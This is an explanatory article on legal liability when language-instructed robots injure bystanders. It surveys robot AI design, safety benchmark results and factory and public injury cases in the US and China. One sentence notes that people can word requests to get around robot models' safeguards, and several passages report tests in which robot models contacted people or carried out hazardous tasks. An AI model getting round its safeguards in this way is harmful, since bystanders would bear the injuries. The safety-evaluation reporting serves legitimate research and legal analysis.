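# Who is liable when a language-instructed robot injures a bystander

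## What is a language-instructed robot, and who could be held responsible for it?

A language-instructed robot is a general-purpose machine that carries out tasks given in ordinary language, using a learned AI model to choose its movements. It works out a new path for each request, in whatever room it is in, whereas a conventional factory robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed in advance. Researchers usually count language-instructed robots as "embodied AI". *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as AI that exists in the physical world and learns through perception and action.

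Some of these robots are being tested in homes. In a model apartment in Wuhan, a household humanoid called SeeLight S1 responded to the request "please prepare breakfast" by fetching bread and microwaving some fried chicken. The meal was on the table in less than eight minutes. The first 100 units had entered household testing by June 2026, according to Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*. Restaurants are trying humanoids too. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots deployed in wide range of applications in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) shows one carrying food to diners in August 2026.

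Sooner or later a language-instructed robot will hurt a bystander, someone who did not buy it, operate it or give it instructions. The loss will then fall on the person who gave the instruction, the business that put the robot there, one of the companies that built it, or the injured person. Barez (2026), a researcher in AI governance at Oxford, notes in *AI robots can go rogue* that nobody has yet tested product liability, warranty or consumer protection law on these robots. Lawyers therefore have to reason by comparison with older machines, which only works if they know what happens inside the robot between receiving an instruction and moving.

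### How a request becomes a movement

Barez gives the example of a robot told to clean up a spill in the kitchen. In a common design, a language model that can also process images receives the instruction and the camera pictures. It identifies the room and the puddle, infers what the speaker wants and plans to find a cloth, go to the puddle and wipe it up. No programmer specified this kitchen or this spill beforehand. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can do this planning. Hansen and Xu (2026) present it in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* as an advance in understanding video and calling other software tools.

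A vision-language-action model then turns each step of the plan into motion. It takes in the current camera images and a short instruction such as "pick up the cloth", and it outputs numbers. In the *HazardArena* experiments (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each output was seven numbers: three for the next position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. Many of these models predict the next motor command much as a chatbot predicts the next word. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, often of a person steering the robot by hand. Developers keep releasing stronger models, most recently the one that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced in November.

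When a robot learns by imitation, nobody writes a line of code telling it to keep its distance from a child, so an investigator in a later lawsuit cannot look for a missing line. Any caution the robot shows comes from its training data or from software added around the model.

A low-level controller below the learned models converts target positions into power for the motors and, on a walking robot, keeps the machine upright. Separate safety functions limit speed and force, and stop the robot when a person comes too close or presses an emergency button. In factories, technical standards specify how reliable these functions must be.

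The stages run at very different speeds. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports timings from a real robot arm, which carried out 30 motor commands a second, while the planning model took 4.3 seconds on average to make a single decision. In the usual arrangement, the planner hands a step to the action model and receives no new information until that step ends. Someone can walk into the robot's path during the step, when the part of the system best able to reason about that person has no image of them yet.

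### Where it goes wrong

Instructions can cause trouble because people leave out most of what they take for granted. Someone who says "clear the table" does not add that the robot should leave the sleeping cat where it is. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for vision-language-action models, includes ambiguous and contradictory instructions among its 13 categories of hazard, along with excessive force and getting too close to heat. Even a clear request can go badly if the model predicts consequences poorly. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk down on a tilted table.

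The robot may also fail to react to a person. For *Tripwire*, Chen and colleagues built 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a human figure mops, chops vegetables, blocks the way or moves the plate the robot is about to grasp. They counted any contact with the figure as failure. The best of the four action models they tested completed 61.9% of the tasks in an empty kitchen and 20.8% with the person present, and it touched the person in about half of all runs.

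Adding a planning model helped, and it helped more when the planner could write a small program that watched for people and halted the arm. The share of runs without contact then rose from 61.3% to 81.3%. A simpler rule, which froze the robot whenever the person was within 0.6 metres, raised the share to 86.0%, but the robot finished only 16.1% of its tasks, compared with 38.7% with the monitoring program. Arguments about whether a maker should have built in more caution will often depend on a similar trade-off between avoiding contact and finishing tasks. The person in these kitchens was a scripted animation, so the percentages are a poor guide to injury rates in a real café or home. On a real arm, with one of the researchers getting in the way, the monitored system succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for the planner without a monitor and 1 for the action model alone.

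Other evidence, however, suggests that vision-language models can make robots safer. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026), a walking robot guided by such a model crossed a space with a mannequin on the floor in all ten runs without touching it. An older method that relied on geometry alone also got across every time, but it hit the mannequin on every run. The mannequin did not move, which makes this an easy case, but a model that can recognise a body on the floor clearly has an advantage over one that registers only shapes. That advantage is inconsistent, though. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) found that household robot models did not reliably keep farther from obstacles that called for more care, even when they avoided hitting them. A court would therefore need figures for the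 specific robot in the case, because it would learn little from the average record of "AI robots".

A robot can also cause harm by carrying out an instruction perfectly. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt, the flow and the path of the hand are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Chatbot developers can forbid certain outputs no matter who asks, but there is no equivalent list of forbidden movements for robots, because whether a movement is dangerous depends on its surroundings.

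In *HazardArena*, Chen and colleagues isolate this problem with pairs of tasks that require the same motion and differ only in the detail that makes one dangerous, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained a widely used action model on safe examples alone and ran it on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin for the baby and harmless stand-ins for the other hazards. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In simulation, further training on only safe tasks raised both rates together. A robot's low rate of completing dangerous tasks may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than caution.

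Mixing in examples of the robot backing off reduced dangerous completions on the real arm to 0.4%, with no loss on the safe tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked almost alike.

In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with a cruder measure. They showed 13 robot models 1,200 artificially generated hazardous scenes, some with an openly harmful instruction and some with an innocent-sounding one, such as turning on a tap over a full sink. Ten of the models produced a movement command every time. Safety training cut one model's rate of such commands from 98.92% to 9.67%, but its score on one standard set of harmless tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1%. The test counted any command above a tiny threshold as unsafe, and no robot moved, so a model that would have backed away from the hazard scored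 as badly as one that would have struck someone. The results are therefore good evidence that these models rarely respond to danger by holding still, but weak evidence about how often they would injure anyone.

People can also misuse these robots deliberately, by wording requests so as to get around the model's safeguards.

Finally, the robot may be unable to stop in time. Cutting the power stops a fixed industrial arm harmlessly, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, says that the safe state of such a robot is balanced standing, which it can maintain only while its software keeps working. An emergency stop therefore has to hand control to a backup program that keeps the robot on its feet, as *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*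 (2026) also explains.

Ding and colleagues measured how long a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, takes to stop. The robot needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. Including the time to detect the person and send the stop signal, the worst case was about 1.1 seconds. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so someone approaching the robot could cover about 1.8 metres before it stopped. Braking harder is not a simple solution, because stopping too abruptly can topple the robot. In this trial, the robot was moving a one-inch cube. If it were carrying a container of hot liquid, the liquid would still be a danger after the robot stopped.

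Independent safety software can offset some of the learned models' weaknesses. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) placed a filter between an action model and the motors to adjust any command likely to cause a collision. On a standard test, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more of its tasks. Barez argues for this kind of protection, which does not depend on the AI being right, along with a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

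After an accident, it may be hard to tell which stage was at fault. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how errors grow from stage to stage, as when a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. A record that the robot completed its task does not show that it acted safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) documents successful runs that broke safety limits, for example through a spike in contact force that was over within a single control step. An investigator would need detailed logs from every stage, and those logs may belong to several companies.

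### The people and companies behind the robot

The instructing user is the person whose words the robot was acting on, such as an employee, a member of the household or a guest. The operator is the business or household that deploys the robot and decides where and how it is used. In a private home, one person often fills both roles. In a restaurant, the roles are usually separate, because the staff speak to the robot and the business decides whether it should be among the tables.

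The robot maker sells the finished machine under its own name. The model developer, often a different company, trained the AI model inside it. Popa (2026) reports in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* that Robot.com's R-noid, a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes, runs on AI from Physical Intelligence. A maker in this position sells a machine whose behaviour depends heavily on another company's training.

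An integrator adapts a robot or its software to a particular site or task, for example by changing its speed limits, adding a gripper or connecting it to a restaurant's ordering system. These changes can make some of the assumptions behind the maker's safety tests wrong.

A remote human operator may also steer the robot for part or all of a task, and an onlooker may not be able to tell. At a robot catering contest in Beijing in August 2026, some robots filled orders at a mock fast-food counter on their own, while others were controlled remotely by a person. Beijing Daily's *机器人配餐员现场闯三关* (2026) reports that teams using remote control could earn only half the points. Whether a person was in control matters a great deal after an injury, because a court can judge a remote operator's conduct as it would anyone else's.

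### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation without having a contract. Bystanders need tort law because they usually have no contract with the companies that built the robot.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, called the claimant or plaintiff, has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a shopkeeper owes customers reasonable care (duty) and fails to take it by leaving a wet floor without a warning sign (breach). A customer slips because of the water (causation) and breaks a wrist (damage). With a learned model, breach and causation are likely to be hard to establish, because nobody chose the particular movement that did the harm, and tracing it back to one careless decision during training may take expert evidence that an injured person cannot afford.

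Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm they caused, however careful they were, but the claimant must still prove damage and causation. American courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, and in many cases the claimant need not prove that the maker was careless. The claimant must still show a defect, which can be just as difficult. A design defect is a danger built into every unit of a product that makes the product legally unsafe, unlike a faulty part in one unit. Robots that run the same version of a model share its errors, so complaints about the model will tend to allege a design defect.

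Comparative fault is the division of a loss according to each party's share of the blame. If a court values an injury at $100,000 and finds the injured person 20% responsible, that person recovers $80,000. Courts can divide damages among several defendants in the same way.

### The café case

The accident below is fictional, and each legal rule will be easier to compare when applied to the same events.

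A café leases a humanoid robot. The robot's maker licensed the AI model from another company, and an integrator raised the robot's walking speed. A café employee tells the robot, "Take the hot soup to the window table, quickly." The robot takes the shortest path and scalds a visitor.

The employee is the instructing user, the café is the operator and the visitor is the bystander. The robot maker, model developer and integrator are three separate companies, and no remote human operator appears in the facts. The facts do not establish which stage of the robot's software failed, if any did, or what the visitor was doing at the time.

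## How have courts treated people hurt by factory robots?

No court has yet decided a case like the café accident. The closest American precedents come from factories, where robots have killed and injured workers since at least 1979. Manufacturing Dive reported that researchers found 77 robot accidents, which caused 93 injuries, in US workplace safety records for 2015 to 2022. In lawsuits over such accidents, the injured person was usually an employee who had entered the robot's work area. One robot maker faced a $10 million verdict, while others left their cases before trial.

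### Why injured workers sue the maker

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed to the third level of an automated storage system to investigate a malfunction. A one-ton transfer vehicle with a mechanical arm struck him from behind and crushed him. His is the first known death caused by a robot. His estate sued Litton, which had designed and built the system, for negligence, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Sullivan, 1987), the jury found Litton liable for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty, which is a promise of reasonable safety that the law adds to a sale. The jury awarded $10 million, and Litton then settled for less without admitting fault.

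Ford entered the case only because Litton brought it in, alleging that Ford had not sent Williams to Litton's training and had let him into the racks without using the lockout system, which keeps a machine switched off while someone is inside it. The estate had good reason not to sue Ford, because under workers' compensation an employee injured at work is paid whether or not the employer was careless, and in return generally loses the right to sue the employer in tort. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls California's version a "compensation bargain", in which workers get faster and more certain payment but give up the larger and more varied damages that a tort claim could bring. California allows exceptions, for example when the employer's conduct falls outside the normal employment relationship. The robot's maker is not part of the bargain, so the worker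 can still sue it.

Compensation can be modest, and employers sometimes contest it. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in 2015 when a robot crushed her head at a car-parts plant in Michigan. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, federal judge Hala Jarbou writes that Holbrook's employer, Ventra, stopped paying her husband in April 2016 because, it said, she had been acting outside the scope of her job. The two sides later settled for $125,000.

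Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is suing Tesla and the robot maker FANUC for $51 million. In July 2023 he was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot that Tesla had moved off the production line. When the engineer tried to remove a motor from its base, the arm allegedly swung free, with a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds behind it, and knocked Hinterdobler unconscious. He is seeking $7 million for past and future medical bills, $30 million for pain, inconvenience and emotional distress, and the rest for lost earnings and household services (Rohrlich, 2025, *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million*). He accuses Tesla of failing to secure the robot and cut its power, and FANUC of negligent design and inadequate instructions.

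He filed the suit in a California state court in the summer of 2025, and it later moved to federal court. According to Manufacturing Dive, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that workers' compensation was his only remedy. We found no ruling on that request or on the claims against FANUC. If Tesla succeeds, FANUC will be the only defendant left, even though several of the allegations concern how Tesla stored and dismantled the machine.

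Litton had been in a similar position and tried to recover its settlement from Ford. It claimed indemnity, meaning full reimbursement, arguing that Ford's promises about training and lockout implied an agreement to cover the loss. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989). Without an express agreement, only a company free of fault could claim indemnity, and the estate had sued Litton for its own negligence, not for Ford's. The workers' compensation statute also barred Litton from recovering part of the settlement from Ford. Litton therefore bore the whole settlement, and no court decided whether Ford had been careless.

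Michigan has kept the fault rule. Its Court of Appeals repeated that a party even 0.01% actively at fault cannot claim common-law indemnity (Michigan Courts, 2022). Makers can protect themselves by writing an indemnity clause into the sales contract, since Levin left express agreements enforceable.

The workers' compensation bar protects the employer, but it does not always protect other companies in the same group. Holbrook's husband also sued Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of Ventra. Flex-N-Gate argued that it was not responsible for Ventra's staff if the two companies were separate, and that workers' compensation barred the claim if they were really one company. Jarbou refused to dismiss the case on that basis in November 2020, because the husband had since found evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own employees helped test and install the equipment.

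### Workers who went past the safeguards

Makers often respond that the worker ignored the safety system. The facts frequently support them, although they do not always settle who was responsible.

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died in July 1981 after he jumped over a safety barrier to check a malfunctioning robot. Opening the barrier would have cut the power. He apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. His colleagues did not know how to operate the robot and could not stop it. No court judgment is known, but labour inspectors investigated and concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the robots and that the machines were not sufficiently regulated. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around the two that remained. Kawasaki was both Urada's employer and the robot's maker, having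 built it under licence from the American company Unimation.

Holbrook's death involved a more complicated system. She maintained robots that assembled trailer hitches in six enclosed zones, separated by walls that lowered partway so that robots could pass parts between zones. To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button outside its door, which stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls while the rest of the line kept running. A green light then showed that the zone was safe to enter, and the worker had to lock the door open. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), Jarbou described what most likely happened. A robot had jammed while reaching over a lowered wall. Holbrook entered its zone, then climbed over the wall into the next zone, which still had power, instead of going around to the door. After she moved the jammed robot, sensors apparently registered a full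 fixture as empty, and a robot from a third zone reached in with a new part and crushed her.

Holbrook's husband sued six companies, including FANUC, which had supplied the robots, and Prodomax, the integrator that had turned them into an assembly line. Prodomax relied on a Michigan rule that a maker is liable for harm caused by misuse of its product only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse, but Jarbou ruled against Prodomax because its own engineering manager had testified that the walls were there to stop people crossing in exactly this way. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches high beside a raised platform in the zone where Holbrook started. It made no difference that nobody had reported earlier climbing, or that climbing was plainly dangerous.

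This ruling removed one defence but did not establish that the line was defective. Jarbou noted that Michigan law has a separate defence for dangers that a maker cannot remove without substantially spoiling the product, and gave chainsaws as an example. The line may have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. The product liability claims against Prodomax survived the September 2021 opinion, but it is not clear how they ended.

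Sometimes a worker who skips a safety step is doing what the employer expects. In *Case Study 2* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, an employee entered a robot cage without locking out the equipment, following the employer's practice. While freeing a jammed arm, the employee tripped an electric eye, a light-beam sensor, and the robot started moving, struck the employee's arm and injected it with grease. A court fined another company, Matcor Automotive, $270,000 after a maintenance worker was permanently injured in a robot cell. OHS Insider reports that workers there routinely skipped lockout for anything they considered a "quick fix". Robot makers therefore have good reason to design for workers who don't follow the manual as well as those who do.

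### Proving that the robot was defective

An injured worker who gets past the misuse defence still has to show what was wrong with the machine. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc* (1997) shows how hard this can be. Michael Payne operated a robot that made aluminium car wheels at a Superior Industries plant in Arkansas. In September 1994 a co-worker found him pinned between the robot's gripper and a wheel inside a drilling machine, and he died two days later. Nobody saw the accident. In an internal report, staff from Superior and ABB blamed Payne's inattention. They found that he had entered the robot's operating area without locking out the robot and had run it at 100% test speed, when Superior's guidelines required 25%. The safety agency cited Superior for removing safety devices and letting employees into the operating area, but deleted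 the citation after Superior agreed to correct the problems.

Payne's estate sued ABB, the robot's maker, for negligence and strict liability. It offered no expert opinion and no witness statements, relying instead on five facts that ABB had admitted:

- The robot did not meet an American safety standard on slow speed. The court considered this irrelevant because the robot had been running at full test speed.
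- Programming errors can make a robot move unexpectedly. The estate had no evidence that an error had done so here.
- A robot may move quickly after a pause if its program tells it to. Nobody showed that this robot had such a program.
- Signals from other equipment can change a robot's movements without warning. Nobody showed that this robot was connected to any.
- The robot had no sensor to detect a person entering its area. The court accepted that a missing safety device can be evidence of a defect, but it would not infer a defect merely because a sensor might have prevented the accident.

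ABB won without a trial. The decision is less favourable to makers than it first appears, because the estate's evidence was so weak. Proof that other makers commonly fitted such sensors, or an expert's opinion that the robot was unsafe without one, could have strengthened the claim that the robot was defective. The estate would also have had to show that the missing sensor caused Payne's death. The court marked the opinion as unpublished, which further limits its value as a precedent.

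Holbrook's husband argued in his complaint that the accident itself proved a design defect, since the robot should never have been able to reach her, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*. He also made a separate claim of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the doctrine that some accidents are by their nature evidence of negligence. The court dismissed that claim because the doctrine was not a valid cause of action in its own right.

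He also had to identify the right company. One robot maker left the suit in 2019 after its engineer inspected the plant and found none of its robots near the accident site. *It Wasn't Me* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Butler Snow, presents this as an inexpensive way for a maker to leave a case before the parties exchange evidence. The parties agreed to let FANUC leave the suit in June 2021, so the court did not rule on whether its robots were defective.

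The husband's best argument was that the programming that coordinated the robots was negligent. Prodomax had set up the line so that opening a door stopped only one zone. Within hours of the death, someone reprogrammed it so that opening any door stopped the whole line, or at least all the zones involved in the accident. The husband made the negligence claim partly to avoid a cap on damages in Michigan's product liability statute. Jarbou decided that the program was itself a product or a component of one, and in any event part of the line's design, so the statute and its cap applied. A finding of gross negligence would lift the cap. The ruling also released Flex-N-Gate, because both sides agreed that it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under the statute.

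Treating software as a product lets someone injured by a program bring a product liability claim, but in Michigan it also limits how much they can recover. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) observes that courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product and that *Holbrook* may be an outlier.

### Changes made after the sale

A robot that is safe when it leaves its manufacturer can become dangerous later. In 1986, a General Motors plant in Tonawanda, New York, bought an automated loading system. A fence surrounded the system, and its gates had interlocks, switches that stop a machine when a gate opens. GM later installed a sliding gate without an interlock. In 1995, Thomas Jones, who worked at the plant, went behind the fence, presumably through that gate, and the system's gripper arms struck his head and pinned him against a pedestal. Safety regulators fined GM for the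 gate and for letting employees work inside the fence while the system was running.

In *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), the New York Appellate Division ruled for every company sued by Jones, who had been hurt by a factory robot system. He had sued the system's designer, the designer's American sales office, the companies that had wired and programmed the system, and others that had since bought part of the business. He alleged negligence, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict product liability. Expert evidence showed that the system had met GM's specifications and that, before GM changed the system, nobody could have entered the fenced area while it was operating. Companies that had supplied only non-defective components were not liable either. The failure-to-warn claim failed because the danger was obvious. That September, the court refused to rehear the case or allow a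 further appeal.

In *Farkas v. Addition Manufacturing Technologies, LLC* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled against a man who suffered severe finger injuries from a machine that clamps and crimps metal tubes. He lost because he could not show that the machine was inherently dangerous or badly guarded when it was first sold.

*Jones* and *Holbrook* differ largely in when the alleged hazard arose. In *Jones*, GM created an opening that the original design had closed, whereas the zone-by-zone shutdown that Holbrook's husband criticised was part of the line when Prodomax delivered it. An integrator's changes can therefore help the maker escape liability, but an integrator can also be liable for the finished system.

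### How far these cases apply to a bystander

Courts would have to extend these decisions to apply them to a language-instructed robot in a café. Factory safety relies mainly on keeping people away from moving machines, and several of the makers' defences depend on someone having broken that separation. A café visitor has had no training, has crossed no fence and has no lockout procedure to follow. A court might still find the visitor careless, for example for stepping backwards into the robot's path while looking at a phone, but that is much less careless than climbing into a powered robot cell.

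The visitor can also sue the café, because workers' compensation does not cover customers. If the robot had scalded a waiter instead, the waiter would probably have to accept compensation from the café and seek anything more from the robot maker, the integrator or the model developer. For makers, this may be the most important difference from the factory cases, because the victim can also sue the business that decided where to use the robot.

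The maker could also argue misuse by blaming the café employee for telling the robot to hurry. The reasoning in *Holbrook* would make that difficult. If the maker had trained the robot to slow down when carrying hot liquids, or had warned cafés against rushing it, those precautions would be evidence that the maker expected people to rush it. Under the Michigan rule, the maker would then lose the misuse defence, though the visitor would still have to prove a defect. Even without such precautions, it is hard to see how a company selling a robot that takes spoken orders could fail to foresee that someone would tell it to work quickly.

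*Jones* is more useful to the maker here, because an integrator raised the robot's walking speed and the maker could argue that the robot was safe until then. But in *Jones* GM had defeated a physical barrier, whereas a robot's speed may be a setting the maker expects integrators to adjust. The maker in *Jones* could also simply show that nobody could get in while the original system was running. A robot built to walk among customers has no such barrier, so its maker would need test results showing how it behaved around people at its original speed. The frequent contact with people in the *Tripwire* kitchen tests suggests such results will not always help the maker.

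The visitor would probably have more trouble with proof than the estate did in *Payne*. Arguing that learned models sometimes make mistakes would probably fail for the same reason as the estate's argument that programming errors can happen. Holbrook's husband could point to something more specific, a different shutdown rule that the plant installed within hours. Nobody can correct a learned model by rewriting a single line in the same way. The visitor might have a better case by pointing to a missing safeguard around the model, such as a speed limit near people or the kind of collision filter that Wilkinson and colleagues tested. An expert could then test whether that safeguard would have prevented the scald, which is the kind of evidence Payne's estate never produced.

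The sensor argument is also stronger outside a factory. In a fenced cell, a person detector is a second layer of protection, but a robot in a café has to detect people because nothing else keeps it away from them. On warnings, a maker could cite *Jones* and argue that everyone knows hot soup burns, but far fewer customers would know that a humanoid can need about a second to stop.

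## What has happened when robots injured members of the public?

Outside factories, robots have injured people in a restaurant, a shopping centre, a museum and a parking garage, and most of the victims in the reported cases were small children. Only one of the accidents below is known to have led to a judgment. No reported decision in China or the United States appears to involve a robot that hurt someone while acting on a request in ordinary language. Some of these robots steered themselves, some followed a set routine and others were controlled by a person, so each accident only partly matches the café case.

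### Robots that deliver food

In March 2024 a food-delivery robot knocked over a three-year-old child who was running around a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China, causing a cut at the left eyebrow. The restaurant paid some of the medical costs and waived the bill for the meal, but the family sued for just over 10,000 yuan (about $1,500), complaining of missing safety signs and poor protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch her child. According to Zhao and Wang (2026), in the People's Daily article *Child Running in Restaurant Knocked Down by Delivery Robot*, the court found that the restaurant had not proved it took adequate precautions and that the child's guardian had also been careless. It ordered the restaurant to bear 50% of the loss.

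The court decided the case under a safety duty in China's Civil Code. Anyone who runs a public place, such as a hotel, shopping centre or station, is liable if they fail to protect people there and someone is harmed. Liability still depends on fault, but this claim is much easier for a victim to make than one about the robot's design. Unlike the estate in *Payne*, the Chaozhou family could win without explaining what the robot had done wrong, because the court was judging the restaurant's precautions, and the restaurant's evidence of them was inadequate.

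Xie Zefen, the judge in the case, later advised businesses to put up clear warning signs, plan the robot's routes sensibly, maintain it, train staff and tell customers where it travels. Most of this advice would work equally well for a language-instructed robot, except the advice about routes, since such a robot has no fixed route to mark on the floor. The decision is the nearest thing to a precedent for the café case, though it came from one local court, involved a small sum and does not bind other Chinese courts.

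The closest American case is still pending. Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant in a garage at Arizona State University in autumn 2023 when a delivery robot owned by Starship Technologies allegedly knocked her down. In her lawsuit, Perez accuses Starship of failing to operate the robot safely. She alleges that it crossed in front of her, then reversed into her as she walked behind it, fracturing her spine. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) also cites a campus police report, according to which the robot drove away and then reversed a second time. The officer noted a cut on her arm.

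Starship both makes and runs its robots, so Perez doesn't have to work out which of several companies to blame, as the café visitor would. The lawyer Josh Kolsrud told KYMA that Arizona requires a human to monitor these robots remotely and at least $100,000 of insurance on each. If the monitor was steering, or should have stepped in, a court can judge the monitor's conduct much as it would judge a careless driver's. If the robot reversed on its own and nobody could have stopped it in time, she will probably need evidence about how Starship designed and tested it.

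*Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after an alleged collision with a robot.

### Robots that perform, and robots that people steer

Most of the other accidents happened at shows. In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing on a stage in a shopping centre in Linyi, in eastern China. Staff had put up a cordon and kept asking people to stay back, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots, and one robot's leg hit a boy during a martial-arts sequence. Liu Xiaocheng, whose company had rented out the robots, told Legal Daily that a robot could not stop the routine in time once it had received the command (Zhao and Pan, 2026, *Robot Rental Disputes Are Frequent*). The company paid all the boy's medical and nutrition costs.

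The Linyi robot was scripted: a person chose when the routine began, and the program fixed every movement after that. A language-instructed robot can be inflexible in the same way, though to a lesser degree, while its planner waits for a step to end. The boy had also crossed a barrier, and robot makers relied on that kind of conduct in the factory cases. The rental company paid anyway, so no court considered whether a cordon is enough when the audience includes many children.

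The injury at the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, took longer to resolve. During a kindergarten visit in November 2025, a staff member demonstrating a robot misjudged the safe distance, and the robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip. The museum and the company that ran the exhibition arranged medical visits for her, and her parents reached a settlement after more than nine months. *When Robot Performances Hurt People* (Hu, 2026), an article in Yicai, reports that a museum employee confirmed the settlement but would not discuss the details, so it isn't public how much was paid or by which of the two organisations.

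Luo Sikai, a lawyer who discussed the case with Hu, thinks the operating company should be liable first if its employee was controlling the robot, because Chinese employers are liable for harm that their staff cause at work. The museum would have only secondary liability. Under the Civil Code, a third party that causes harm must pay for it, and the business running the venue covers a share that reflects its own failure to keep people safe. Secondary liability matters mainly when the third party cannot pay in full. The museum could then reclaim its payment from the operating company. Luo thinks the company whose brand is on the robot owes nothing unless someone shows that the robot was defective.

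In June 2026, a two-year-old girl in Wuhan crouched down to play with a robot dog outside a robot shop, and it ran into her forehead. Her family told Zhao and Wang that another child was operating it and that no one from the shop had warned them. A shop assistant said that staff usually tell children to keep their distance and stay with any child operating a robot, and that the shop would now fence off an area. It is not clear whether anyone has paid compensation.

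Of these accidents, this one comes closest to a robot hurting a bystander because of a member of the public's instructions, although the child used the controls instead of speaking. If a court treated that child as the third party, the girl's family would have to seek compensation first from that child's parents and only then from the shop that let the child drive the machine. A court could avoid this result by finding that the shop itself caused the injury by handing over the controls with a toddler close by. Shops and cafés that let customers talk to their robots will raise the same problem.

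A video that spread in early June 2026 showed a humanoid kicking a young child during another martial-arts demonstration. The child was not seriously hurt. It isn't clear who was controlling the robot or whether anyone paid compensation. In *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, Nisevic and Ge (2026) argue that the public debate about liability should have started by asking why the robot was able to hurt a child at all. That includes what it could perceive, whether its safety limits were set properly and whether anyone was really in control.

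Zhou Di, an engineer who advises China's science ministry, told Hu that crowds block a robot's sensors and that robots are not yet reliable at avoiding people who move suddenly. Performances can be made safer, but many shows do not reduce the robot's force or range of movement because that would spoil the effect. The operators may also have little training. A former rental worker told Hu that a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two, and that the job requires no licence.

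### Why the people running the robot have usually paid

In Chaozhou the restaurant paid half, and in Linyi the rental company paid everything. The museum and its operating company probably paid the settlement in Xiangyang, since they dealt with the family. In an older case, however, the robot's maker said that it had compensated the victim. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot drove into the glass of a display stand, and a broken piece cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers said that an exhibitor's employee had pressed forward instead of reverse, and the maker denied that the machine was faulty.

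The maker also explained that the robot's face cover had been open, which switched off the sensors it used to avoid obstacles. A lawyer for the visitor could have argued that the design was defective, because employees will sometimes press the wrong button and a robot arguably should not be able to drive at normal speed with its sensors off. Because the maker paid, nobody had to decide whether the injury was due to the employee's mistake, a design defect or both.

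These payments do not show who would have lost in court. Liu told Zhao and Pan that his company's contracts cover basics such as payment and the length of the show, and rarely mention accidents. He said rental companies mostly choose to bear the whole cost because they want to avoid disputes and keep their clients. But they do not always do so. In December 2025 a humanoid fell over on a red carpet at a restaurant opening in Hangzhou and smashed a drinks machine. The organiser blamed the rental company's handling of the robot, and the rental company said it had asked for a level floor. Each side bore its own loss.

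The known injuries in China were also fairly minor. A company may willingly pay for a few stitches to protect its reputation, and most of these firms know little about how to insure their robots. But Perez alleges a fractured spine with lifelong effects, and in a case that large, each company has a strong reason to argue that another one caused the harm.

### When a Chinese victim can sue the maker

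China's Civil Code lets anyone harmed by a defective product claim against its producer or seller. On 7 September 2026 the country's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, confirmed in Article 9 of its *Opinions on Hearing AI-Related Disputes in Accordance with Law* that producers and sellers are liable when a defect in an AI product causes harm. The document guides lower courts in applying existing law, since China has no general AI statute.

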